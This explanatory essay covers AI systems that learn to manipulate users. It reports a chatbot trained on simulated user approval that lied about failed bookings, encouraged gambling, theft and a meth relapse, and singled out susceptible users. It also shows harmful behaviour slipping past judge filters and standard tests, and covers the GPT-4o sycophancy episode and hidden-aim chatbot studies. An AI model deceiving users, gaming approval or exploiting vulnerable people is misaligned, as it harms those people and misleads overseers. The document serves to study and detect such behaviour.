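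4. A method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization makes the chatbot more likely to give replies like those in the first group and less likely to give replies like those in the second.

Training then repeats from step 1 with the new version of the chatbot until the ratings stop rising. The method in step 4 suits users' ratings because it needs only a rating of a single reply, while many other methods need someone to compare two replies to the same message.

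Williams and colleagues designed the situations and decided what the simulated users would approve of. The chatbot learned its own ways to win that approval by producing varied replies and keeping those that scored well.

### What the chatbot learned in four settings

| Setting | What the user brings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong urge to gamble, smoke, steal or do something else harmful | Encourage the urge and leave out the consequences |
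| Booking help | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, which always fails | Claim success, carry on as if nothing had failed, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on risky acts | Doubts about whether to try something harmful | Play down the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

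In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it to buy more tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her on how to avoid getting caught.

The booking setting shows how a short horizon can reward a lie. The user could not see the error message, and the conversation ended after two exchanges, before the user could discover at the airport that they had no ticket. The chatbot also learned a subtler tactic, asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The error message included an instruction not to suggest a booking after a failure, which may have made this tactic easier to find.

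The politics result fits a theoretical argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, which considers an adviser that aims both to be accurate and to make its user feel well off. It tilts its answers towards what the user would like to believe. Users who expect the tilt can correct for it, but they still learn less because the answers depend less on the facts. Users who underestimate the tilt take the adviser's agreement as stronger evidence than it is.

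Before this training, the chatbot behaved well in nearly all situations, except for some in the risky-acts setting and a tendency to agree with users about politics. The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers saw the same pattern in three models from Google's Gemma-2 family, the largest of which is more than three times the size of Llama. Some of the behaviour carried over to new settings. For example, a chatbot trained only to give advice on risky acts also consistently lied about bookings.

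### Finding the susceptible 2%

In those first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. That is plausible for bookings, where users can't see a hidden error, but not for therapy, where many people would rate honest advice more highly. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users approved of replies that supported their harmful urges, and the others did not. The chatbot received notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot.

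Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful replies while continuing to give the others appropriate advice. Some invented ratings show why this pays:

| Replies | Rating from 98 ordinary users | Rating from 2 gameable users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 7 | 3 | 6.92 |
| Harmful replies for everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Harmful replies for gameable users only | 7 | 9 | 7.04 |

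The contextual bandit in the exercise app likewise learned to send guilt-inducing reminders only to the people who responded to them. In the chatbot example, targeting raises the average by just 0.12 points, so a company looking at the total would see a slightly more popular chatbot.

The word "gullible" could have been too strong a hint, so the researchers tried other ways of distinguishing the groups, this time with half the users gameable. In one version, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the rest liked blue. The chatbot learned to target gameable users faster in this version than when the notes described them as gullible. The researchers suggest that describing users as gullible may have made a safety-trained model more careful.

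In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to infer which users were gameable as the conversation went on. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users, but also in 20% of conversations with other users. Targeting can therefore be inaccurate and harm people who would never have rewarded the harmful replies.

This is a clear example of learned exploitation, although the people are simulated. The chatbot encourages someone who is struggling to quit cigarettes to keep smoking, because that person will thank it. A model trained with paid raters has less opportunity to do this because it usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

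### Safety training, filters and tests

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful replies, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data.

The second used another model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge that removed harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. One of the four versions tested gave the judge written principles, and another used the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes but led it to talk users out of booking. The judge often missed this, although its instructions explained that the user could not see the errors.

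The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In conversations about therapy and politics, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. In conversations about bookings and risky acts, many harmful examples were too subtle for the judge to detect.

Standard tests rarely revealed the problem either. Two tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them regardless of the facts. One checked whether the chatbot changed its answer to a quiz question when the user suggested a wrong one, and the other whether it praised a poem more when the user claimed to like it. A third test measured how often the chatbot completed sentences offensively. Training on users' approval often made no difference to the scores, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained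 chatbot scored the same as the original. The tests include no gullible user with a gambling problem, so they never trigger the behaviour. Adding safety examples improved some scores without removing the harm in therapy conversations, which could make a company think it had fixed the problem.

The researchers also asked the chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying, and it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, a man three days off methamphetamine was afraid of losing his job because he could not stay awake. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, the chatbot wrote in its reasoning that he needed the drug to keep working. When the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it urged him not to relapse. Written reasoning may not show how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence that the chatbot planned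 to manipulate him. But it suggests that a reviewer who reads the reasoning could find a caring explanation for dangerous advice.

### Objections to the experiment

The most obvious objection is that no real person rated anything. Williams and colleagues respond that their result needs only a small minority of real users to reward harmful replies, since the chatbot can find that minority. They also argue that repeatedly deploying such chatbots to collect real ratings would be costly and might be unethical. They cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing real people that wrong answers were right. That study supports the general mechanism but doesn't show that a model would pick out vulnerable users.

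A more specific weakness of the risky-acts setting is that the simulation gave users a good experience whenever they did the harmful thing, which improved their later ratings. The researchers concede that both this and a booking tool that always fails are unrealistic. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. The 2% is likewise the share of gameable users in a simulation, so it doesn't measure how many real users are vulnerable.

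A third objection is that Llama-3-8B was a small model even in 2024, and a better one might recognize that encouraging addiction is wrong. The Gemma results are evidence against this only for models with up to 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, because the problem comes from the ratings. They also tested longer conversations, of up to ten steps, but the results were inconclusive. Training became unstable, and the harm did not increase significantly.

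### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Real users encountered a milder version of the problem in April 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

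OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including changes to the model's memory of users and the use of more recent data, had together weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer agreement.

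The model learned this form of steering, since nobody at OpenAI wrote the flattery into it. Based on the company's account, users' approval probably contributed, but OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a test of the ratings alone. It also saw cases where the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly. The episode is therefore good evidence that a deployed model can learn to please people in harmful ways, but not that it learned to single out susceptible people.

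OpenAI's tests missed the problem for much the same reason as the tests in the Williams experiment. The company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. A small number of users tried the new version and liked it, but their thumbs-up ratings were unlikely to reveal a fault caused by training the model to earn such ratings. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. Unlike Lyft's managers, who once rejected a message that had won its test, OpenAI relied on the favorable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

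### Advisers with a hidden aim

Experiments with real people can show whether a chatbot's advice changes their decisions. Most of these experiments have used models instructed to manipulate, so they test how easily people are influenced but not whether training on approval leads a chatbot to influence them.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 participants hypothetical decisions about money, such as which product to buy, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to a chatbot. One chatbot tried to help, a second had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a set of psychological tactics.

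| Chatbot | Money: moved to a harmful option | Money: moved to the best option | Emotional: moved to a harmful option | Emotional: moved to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives rates of harmful financial choices of 35.8% with the helpful chatbot and 62.3% with the chatbot that had a hidden aim, which would make the gap smaller but still large. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice.

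The tactics did not lead more people to choose harmful options, but they may have made people more suspicious. In the financial decisions, 29% of participants whose chatbot used the tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13% of those whose chatbot had only the hidden aim. Most people still found both chatbots helpful. In the financial decisions, 79% found the chatbot with tactics helpful, compared with 98% for the honest chatbot. Users' approval would therefore have been a poor guide to the quality of the advice.

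Models can also target susceptible people without special training when their instructions include a sales goal. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants. In one example, a customer who is very short of money asks an airline's chatbot whether to accept a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When given hidden instructions to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to accept the voucher.

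Jiang and colleagues found that 14 of the 15 models promoted the company's choice, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do it. They compared messages that differed by one sentence, which might say that money was tight or that it was not an issue. In the nine open models, mentioning money trouble increased the effect of a sales goal on exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points, and mentioning distress increased it by 6.7 points. Customers who said they knew little about the subject got fewer exploitative replies than those who said they knew it well. One recent model, GPT-6.1-sol, almost never promoted the company's choice, so developers can apparently prevent this behaviour. The study measured only what the models wrote and did not test whether real customers would follow the advice.

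### How often a model manipulates and how well

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a company could not measure the danger just by counting manipulative replies. The 10,101 participants, from Britain, the United States and India, considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side, and others read one-sided information cards.

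The researchers told the model either to use manipulative techniques such as guilt, fear and false urgency, or to pursue the same kind of goal without deceiving anyone. To see whether people would act on their views, the researchers offered them a chance to sign a petition or give up part of a bonus. In the investment task, for example, people divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake £1 of bonus money on their choice.

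How often a model manipulates does not reliably predict how well the manipulation works. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative technique when the model was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or led them to act, and both generally did better than the cards. In the investment task, however, the instructed version strengthened more people's existing views, and in the health task it led more people to switch sides.

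Some techniques may put people off. Participants were less likely to come to agree with the model in conversations where it used guilt or fear, and more likely where it disparaged other groups or raised doubts about the participant's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting.

The outcome figures also include honest persuasion, since a good argument may change a person's mind. Part of the advantage over the cards may come from having a conversation. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a model that seems harmless in one country could be influential in another.

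The difference between how often a technique is used and how often it works matters for training. If guilt doesn't change people's decisions, an optimizer rewarded for changing them will favour whatever does, including techniques nobody has listed. The booking chatbot did something similar when the filter blocked its lies.

### What developers propose

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first response to the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That could discourage a chatbot from lying about a booking, because the traveller would eventually find out. But it could also reward a chatbot for making people dependent on it, just as a longer horizon can reward a recommender for changing its users' tastes. In its fuller account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release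 over a model's behaviour even when users' ratings looked good. This second promise is more useful against the failure in April 2025, because it lets a person's judgment override the score.

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with Akbulut and colleagues' method and published the results with the model's safety documents. King (2026) introduces the research for the company in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* and describes it as being about the potential for people to misuse AI to manipulate others. That covers a business that tells its chatbot to push a bad product. A model that learns to manipulate because users reward it is a different problem, since it can do so without anyone intending misuse.

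Some researchers outside the companies want training to follow individual users more closely. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that averaging everyone's ratings produces a chatbot that suits nobody well. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like carefully qualified ones, the minority gets a chatbot trained to suit the majority. She proposes learning from each user's ratings, corrections and engagement, and thinks the risk of manipulation is manageable if the same safety limits apply to everyone.

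The case for personalization is strong when people differ in how much detail they want or which examples they understand. But a chatbot that can learn who prefers short answers can also learn who rewards bad advice, as one did with the users who liked red. Gârbacea's proposal therefore depends on how well the shared limits work. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, neither safety examples nor a judge model worked in all four settings.

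## When influence counts as manipulation

Most people would readily call a chatbot manipulative if it encouraged a gambler to keep gambling. It is less clear whether a message is manipulative if it tells a driver that another $10 would bring the day's earnings to $330. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with persuasion, which gives people reasons they can weigh, and with coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. But some influence seems to fit none of the three. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) gives the example of dressing up for a job interview. A smart suit is poor evidence of what someone is like on an ordinary day, yet it would be odd to call wearing one manipulation.

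### Four definitions

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. They imagine someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. If friends openly tempt the drinker with martinis, giving in is still the drinker's own decision. But if friends secretly agree to post articles about alcohol and weight gain where the drinker will see them, and the drinker stays sober, they have manipulated the drinker. This is true even though the drinker agrees that staying sober was the better choice.

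On this view, an influence is hidden if people are unaware of it or if it defeats assumptions they can normally rely on. Manipulation usually works by exploiting a weakness in how people decide, and it is more worrying the more closely it targets one person's weaknesses. Hiddenness is its only strictly necessary feature, however. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), a shorter paper by the same three philosophers, makes exploiting a weakness part of the definition of online manipulation.

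In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*, called an action manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's ability to reflect and deliberate before they choose. Susser and colleagues object to the word "sufficiently". Sunstein allows that hidden manipulation might be justified to stop a kidnapping. But if the trick was justified, it presumably engaged the kidnapper's ability to reflect as much as it should have, so by his definition it was not manipulation.

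*Defining Manipulation* (2025), the opening chapter of Sunstein's book, describes manipulation as influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Respect is hard to measure, but this definition allows for justified manipulation, since someone can fail to respect a kidnapper's capacity for choice and still do the right thing. Sunstein doubts that any single definition covers every case.

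The philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt to make people's attitudes go wrong. In his 1996 account, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals, as Iago does when he fills Othello with groundless suspicion. Noggle applies the manipulator's own ideals, so a person who sincerely passes on a false belief is not manipulating anyone. Anne Barnhill's version instead uses ideals that usually serve the target's interests.

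This approach has trouble accounting for nagging and peer pressure, which can work without trickery. In his own 2025 book, also called *Manipulation*, Noggle defines manipulation more broadly as influence that works by inducing a mistake. He includes nagging and emotional blackmail, since someone who gives in to nagging against their better judgment has made a mistake.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do something and picks a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons for doing it. Moti Gorin's similar definition is narrower and covers only influence that *deliberately* fails to track reasons. Under Klenk's test, an app's notifications are manipulative if the designers would have chosen them even if the notifications had revealed no reasons to the user. (Klenk's discussion of the meditation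 app Headspace mistakenly reverses this condition, but his definition requires the version given here.) Klenk uses the word neutrally. Parents often influence small children this way, and he suspects that it is often permissible.

### Four marks for AI systems

All these definitions were made with human manipulators in mind. Carroll and colleagues examine four features that a definition for AI systems could use, and suggest ways to measure each.

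| Mark | What it means | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing the person would raise the system's reward | Check on a causal diagram whether a path runs from the system's actions, through the person, to the reward | The system may never act on the incentive |
| Intent | The system behaves as if it had planned the influence to serve its objective | Change what the influence achieves and see whether the system changes its behaviour | Researchers have not agreed on a test |
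| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Ask people, or test how well they understand the system | People may be wrong, or may say yes because the question suggests it |
| Harm | The person is worse off than if the system had not acted | Compare the person with an estimate of how they would otherwise have changed | Someone has to decide which changes are bad |

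An incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating novels and internet arguments, even if those habits bring it no reward.

Intent is on the list so that accidents don't count as manipulation. On its first day, the exercise app's bandit chooses between the neutral reminder and the guilt-inducing one almost at random. A guilt-inducing reminder sent that day might be harmful, and the reward might favour it, but it is not yet part of a pattern. A pattern has formed by the time the bandit chooses that reminder in 97% of cases.

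Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably essential to manipulation. They argue that people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. That division seems too neat. Someone who sees through a guilt trip, resents it and gives in anyway has not agreed in any meaningful sense, but "coerced" is a strong word for what happened.

Harm raises the most political disagreement. A news recommender that changes nobody's beliefs would be useless, so a definition of manipulation cannot count every change in belief as harm. But any list of harmful changes will reflect the views of whoever wrote it.

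### The definitions applied to four cases

The table applies the four philosophical definitions to influences from earlier sections. Susser and colleagues judged the log-off message themselves. The other verdicts are inferences from the definitions, and some are less certain than others.

| Definition | Surge multiplier | Log-off message ($10 short of $330) | Guilt-inducing reminder | Walking prompt |
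|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | No | Not the message, but perhaps the choice of who gets it | No |
| Disrespect for reflective choice (Sunstein) | No | Probably | Probably | No |
| Inducing a mistake (Noggle) | No, if the price is accurate | Yes, if the figure is meaningless | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | No |
| Carelessness about reasons (Klenk) | Depends on why Uber chose it | Probably | Probably | Probably not |

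Uber's surge multiplier is hard to call manipulative, because extra pay is a reason to drive somewhere and the map shows it openly. Only Klenk's definition leaves room for doubt. If Uber would have used any method that moved cars, it was careless in his sense, even though the method it chose was honest. Klenk accepts that his definition makes a great many commercial dealings manipulative, and replies that manipulation need not be wrong. His reply is consistent, but it makes the definition less useful for identifying the dealings that should worry people.

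Susser and colleagues criticize another part of the drivers' map more strongly. They consider it clearly manipulative to mislead drivers with heat maps that mix current demand with predictions. Their criticism applies less strongly to Uber's later map, which marks forecasts in grey and current surges in orange.

Proponents of the hidden-influence view don't consider the log-off message manipulative, because it is neither hidden nor closely targeted, although they agree that it exploits people's attachment to goals. They would worry if the company secretly based the target on the driver's bills and sent the message when the driver was desperate. Under Noggle's definition, the message is manipulative because a driver who keeps working to reach $330 has given weight to a number that deserves none. The message could also count as manipulation under the hidden-influence view if the app simply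 picks whatever sum is slightly above the driver's current earnings, because a driver who assumes that $330 means something doesn't know how the target was chosen.

The definitions differ most sharply on the guilt-inducing reminder. Susser and colleagues deny that an open guilt trip is manipulation, since a person who notices it can weigh it like any other consideration. Klenk thinks this is plainly wrong and borrows an example from Barnhill, in which a father tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. Most people would call his tactic manipulative even though it is obvious, which supports Klenk's view.

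In the exercise app, though, part of the influence is hidden. Long-standing users can read the message "You are letting yourself down again", but they don't know that the system sends it to them because people like them respond to guilt. On the hidden-influence view, the targeting could therefore be manipulative even if the wording is not.

The walking prompt hardly counts as manipulation under any of the definitions. HeartSteps participants had joined a study of physical activity, so a suggestion to walk reminded them of a reason they already had. Under Klenk's definition, the researchers are easier to clear of manipulation than their algorithm, which was rewarded for steps and would have favoured any prompt that got people to walk more.

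The definitions disagree because Susser and colleagues focus on what the person knows, while Klenk focuses on what the influencer cares about. A driver can know all about a message and still make a mistake because of it, and a company that cares only about profit can offer an honest price.

### Unavoidable influence and honest prices

Defenders of nudges argue that no arrangement is neutral. A cafeteria has to put its food in some order, and a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. If some influence is inevitable, they say, choosing it deliberately cannot be manipulation.

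An influence can be manipulative even when some influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is riding a packed subway car to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The defence that influence is unavoidable also applies only to things that have to be arranged somehow. An app has to list its options in some order, but it doesn't have to send a message when a driver tries to go home.

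Continual testing weakens the defence further. Susser and colleagues note that most of the nudges Thaler and Sunstein recommend are the same for everyone, unlike Yeung's hypernudges. A cafeteria director might instead film every child, rearrange the counter as each one approaches, and keep whichever layout sells that child the most cake. The food would still have to go somewhere, but that wouldn't explain why the cake was where it was. Tailoring isn't objectionable in itself, since HeartSteps tailored its prompts partly to leave people alone. It becomes objectionable when the system adapts to a person's weaknesses rather than their goals.

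Price incentives are easier to defend. Susser and colleagues describe a car dealership manager who wants her staff to work late. If she offers overtime pay, she is persuading them, because she makes the offer openly and they can refuse it. This kind of incentive changes people's options without interfering with their judgment. By this reasoning, paying drivers a surge rate or a threshold bonus is more respectful than sending them a cleverly worded message.

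But this reasoning depends on people understanding the offer. The hypothetical system that learned to offer £8 to a driver behind on the rent and £10 to one with savings showed each driver the price but not the reason for it. Susser and colleagues use the health warnings on cigarette packets to show why a hidden reason can matter. Smokers assume the government wants them to be healthier. If they learned that the alcohol industry had paid officials to introduce the warnings so that people would drink instead of smoke, they would rightly feel manipulated, even though every warning was visible. A driver who assumes an offer reflects the trip is in a similar position if it actually reflects the driver's record of accepting low pay. Uber denies setting pay this way.

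Setting terms for a driver by an undisclosed formula differs from haggling, which nobody calls manipulation even though market traders have always sized up their customers. Both sides in a haggle know that they are haggling, and the customer can size up the trader too, but a driver facing the formula has neither advantage.

Manipulation may also be the wrong complaint. Susser and colleagues observe that an incentive one person can resist may be irresistible to another with no other prospects. If a driver fully understands a poor offer but takes it because there is no other work, the complaint is about bargaining power, and more transparency would not resolve it.

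### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Susser and colleagues say a bandit algorithm can't manipulate people, because they count only influence that someone means to hide. They reason that people expect chance and nature to affect them in ways they don't notice, but don't expect another mind to meddle with their decisions. Noggle's earlier definition also requires a mind, since it depends on what *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* describes as norms and ideals "endorsed by the influencer", and a bandit algorithm endorses nothing. Under both definitions, the algorithm is a hazard, like an icy road.

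Unlike an icy road, which doesn't get icier where people are most likely to fall, a bandit algorithm sends more of whatever works to the people it works on. Carroll and colleagues therefore define intent by behaviour, without supposing that the system has a mind. They cite Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner's definition, under which a system intends an action if it performs it, could have done something else, and, by its own estimate, no other action would score higher. Henry Ashton, one of Carroll's co-authors, has proposed that a system intends a *result* if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it.

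The exercise app's bandit meets the first definition whenever it sends the guilt-inducing reminder because it estimates that more users will return. Under Ashton's definition, it might intend users to come back, which it observes and predicts, but it cannot intend them to feel guilty, because it has no record of guilt. The approval-trained chatbot is a stronger candidate for manipulation, since it inferred from the conversation which users would welcome harmful advice.

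Recklessness offers a way round the problem. According to the philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, people can manipulate others without realising it if they pursue an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. That describes a company that wants more returns and lets its software try any message that might produce them.

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk argues that technology can manipulate people even if it has no intentions. Klenk also suggests that machines may be unable to avoid manipulation, because they cannot aim to show people reasons. This is true of a bandit algorithm, which handles its messages only as option A and option B. The claim is harder to maintain for language models, which can set out the case for and against a decision, although training on approval may reward them for leaving out one side.

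Separating what happened to the user from who is to blame resolves much of the dispute. If an app sends a user scolding messages because that user is susceptible to them, the user is in the same position whether a marketing manager or a bandit algorithm found the weakness. The absence of intent matters when assigning blame, and the people who chose the algorithm's reward and permitted messages are better candidates for blame than the software.

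### Does disclosure cure it?

If manipulation has to be hidden, it should end once the person being manipulated learns of it. Susser and colleagues argue that people who learn of someone's plan to influence them can treat that plan as one more fact to consider.

An experiment gives this view some support. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some of them used an interface that labelled the chatbot's manipulative tactics, highlighted the wording and explained the hidden incentive. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people who saw no disclosures.

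The interface interrupted the conversation and then commented on individual messages, so it was far more noticeable than a line of small print. Even so, when Smith and colleagues tested an early version on 12 people, hardly anyone used the panel listing every tactic used so far, and some found it overwhelming. They also cite earlier research in which disclosure alone failed or backfired. Some people gave biased advice too much weight, and others felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. A note at the foot of an announcement, like Uber's statement that its earnings forecasts are not a guarantee, is unlikely to have an effect near 78%.

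Klenk objects that disclosure can fully inform people without ending the manipulation. He imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing who has no plans to have children. As she approaches 30, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why they appear and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision.

He adds that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend on whether the victim notices it. If a car buyer happens to see through a salesman's tricks, the buyer was not manipulated, though the salesman behaved no better. Buyers who fail to notice may then seem partly at fault, and governments may prefer educating the public to restraining companies. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this objection, because they distinguish manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative *practices*, which a reasonable person should expect to result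 in manipulation. The salesman's tricks would therefore still count as manipulative practices even if one buyer saw through them. But the distinction does not help with Zaire, who knew about the influence all along.

It is unclear how much a company would have to disclose. Sunstein asks whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that people need only a rough idea of the purpose and the method, which most smokers can work out for themselves. Even that is difficult when a system learns how to steer people, because the company may not know which weakness the system has found. The company could still disclose the system's reward, for example by telling users that the system sends whichever message brings the most people back.

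### What if the person later approves?

Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to leave people better off by their own judgment, which suggests asking them. Carroll and colleagues propose that a platform could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month and, after a change, whether they approve of that change. This is attractive because users would decide which changes were harmful, rather than a regulator or an engineer. Someone who is glad to be reminded to walk seems to have little to complain about.

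A person's approval of an influence is weaker evidence when the influence produced that approval. Bob, the user a recommender turned into a conspiracy theorist, would say afterwards that he was delighted. Continued use does not show approval either. In the epilogue to his 2025 book, Sunstein discusses goods that people buy but wish did not exist. Someone might keep an app only because all their friends are on it, and be relieved if it closed down. Carroll and colleagues also warn that a platform has a conflict of interest if its users say they would like to spend less time on it.

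Even sincere approval may not settle whether someone was manipulated. The person whose friends secretly posted articles about alcohol was pleased to have stayed sober, yet Susser and colleagues still call what the friends did manipulation. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), another chapter of Sunstein's book, helps to explain how both can be true by giving two separate reasons why manipulation is wrong. Manipulation fails to respect people's autonomy, and it replaces their choices with those of outsiders who usually know less about their lives. Later approval is a good answer to the objection about outsiders' ignorance, because it suggests that they judged correctly. It is a much weaker answer to the objection about autonomy, since the person still had no say at the time.

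In *Manipulation*, Sunstein accepts that an act can be both manipulative and good, as when someone manipulates a spouse to protect them from a serious health risk. Approval is therefore better evidence that manipulation was justified than that no manipulation occurred.

Asking people to agree in advance avoids most of these problems. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics, and HeartSteps participants agreed to prompts before receiving any. The exercise app could ask new users whether they want reminders that play on guilt. Some would probably say yes, as people do when they hire a strict trainer. The app could then leave everyone else out of the test, even if the message might have worked well on them.

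## How to detect learned exploitation

Suppose the company behind the exercise app asks its users every month to rate, out of 100, how well the app is serving them. The guilt-inducing reminders lower the rating by 30 points among the 2% of users who take them hardest, and make no difference to anyone else. The average falls by only 0.6 points (2% of 30). If the reminders instead raise everyone else's rating by one point, the average goes up.

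A drop of 0.6 points is also hard to tell from chance. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the company would need about 27,000 users who got the reminders and 27,000 who did not to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To detect the 30-point drop, it would need only about a dozen susceptible people in each group. A random sample of 600 users would contain that many, but the company would have to know which users they were.

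Standard tests also found nothing wrong with the chatbots trained on users' approval when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues warn against relying on such overall scores and suggest inspecting conversations like those used to train the chatbot, because the harmful behaviour may not appear anywhere else. Only the developer can do this, since outsiders don't have the training conversations.

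### What an investigator has to show

Evidence of learned exploitation has three parts:

1. The system treats susceptible people differently from others.
2. The difference comes from optimization, not from a rule that somebody wrote.
3. The susceptible people end up worse off by their own standards.

Evidence for one part of learned exploitation is only weak evidence for the others. An incentive diagram can show that a system would gain by treating some people differently, but not that it does so. HeartSteps treated people differently, but partly to avoid prompting them too often. A system can also exploit everyone in the same way, as the chatbot did when it lied about bookings. Comparing groups won't reveal that kind of harm, but it is easier to detect because anyone who measures the average outcome can see it.

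Detecting exploitation also requires a way to measure outcomes by users' own standards. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* proposes judging recommenders by whether outcomes match users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences", which means asking people what they want when they are not scrolling. Another possible measure is regret, which *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) treats as a person's own comparison of what happened with what could have happened. The paper cites an analysis of more than 34,000 smartphone screenshots, in which regret was highest when people had strayed from what they picked up the phone to do, as they did in about 60% of sessions.

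Reported regret is good evidence of exploitation, but a lack of reported regret is weaker evidence that none occurred, because people may not know what they missed or the system may already have changed their tastes.

### Tests a company can run on itself

The basic tool is a holdout, a random group of users whom the company exempts from a change so that it can compare them with everyone else. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) calls on platforms to run holdouts continuously for at least 12 months, publish the overall results and let an independent auditor check them. It also recommends that platforms measure and publish the harm to groups at particular risk, because an average across all users can hide it.

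Companies usually test for much less time. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who put the typical length of an experiment at between three days and three months. Most of them did not think this caused many wrong decisions. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. But results do sometimes reverse:

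| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook ranked posts with fewer checks on quality for a test group | After one month, posts seen up about 0.4% | After two years, less activity overall |
| Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was above the comparison group's |
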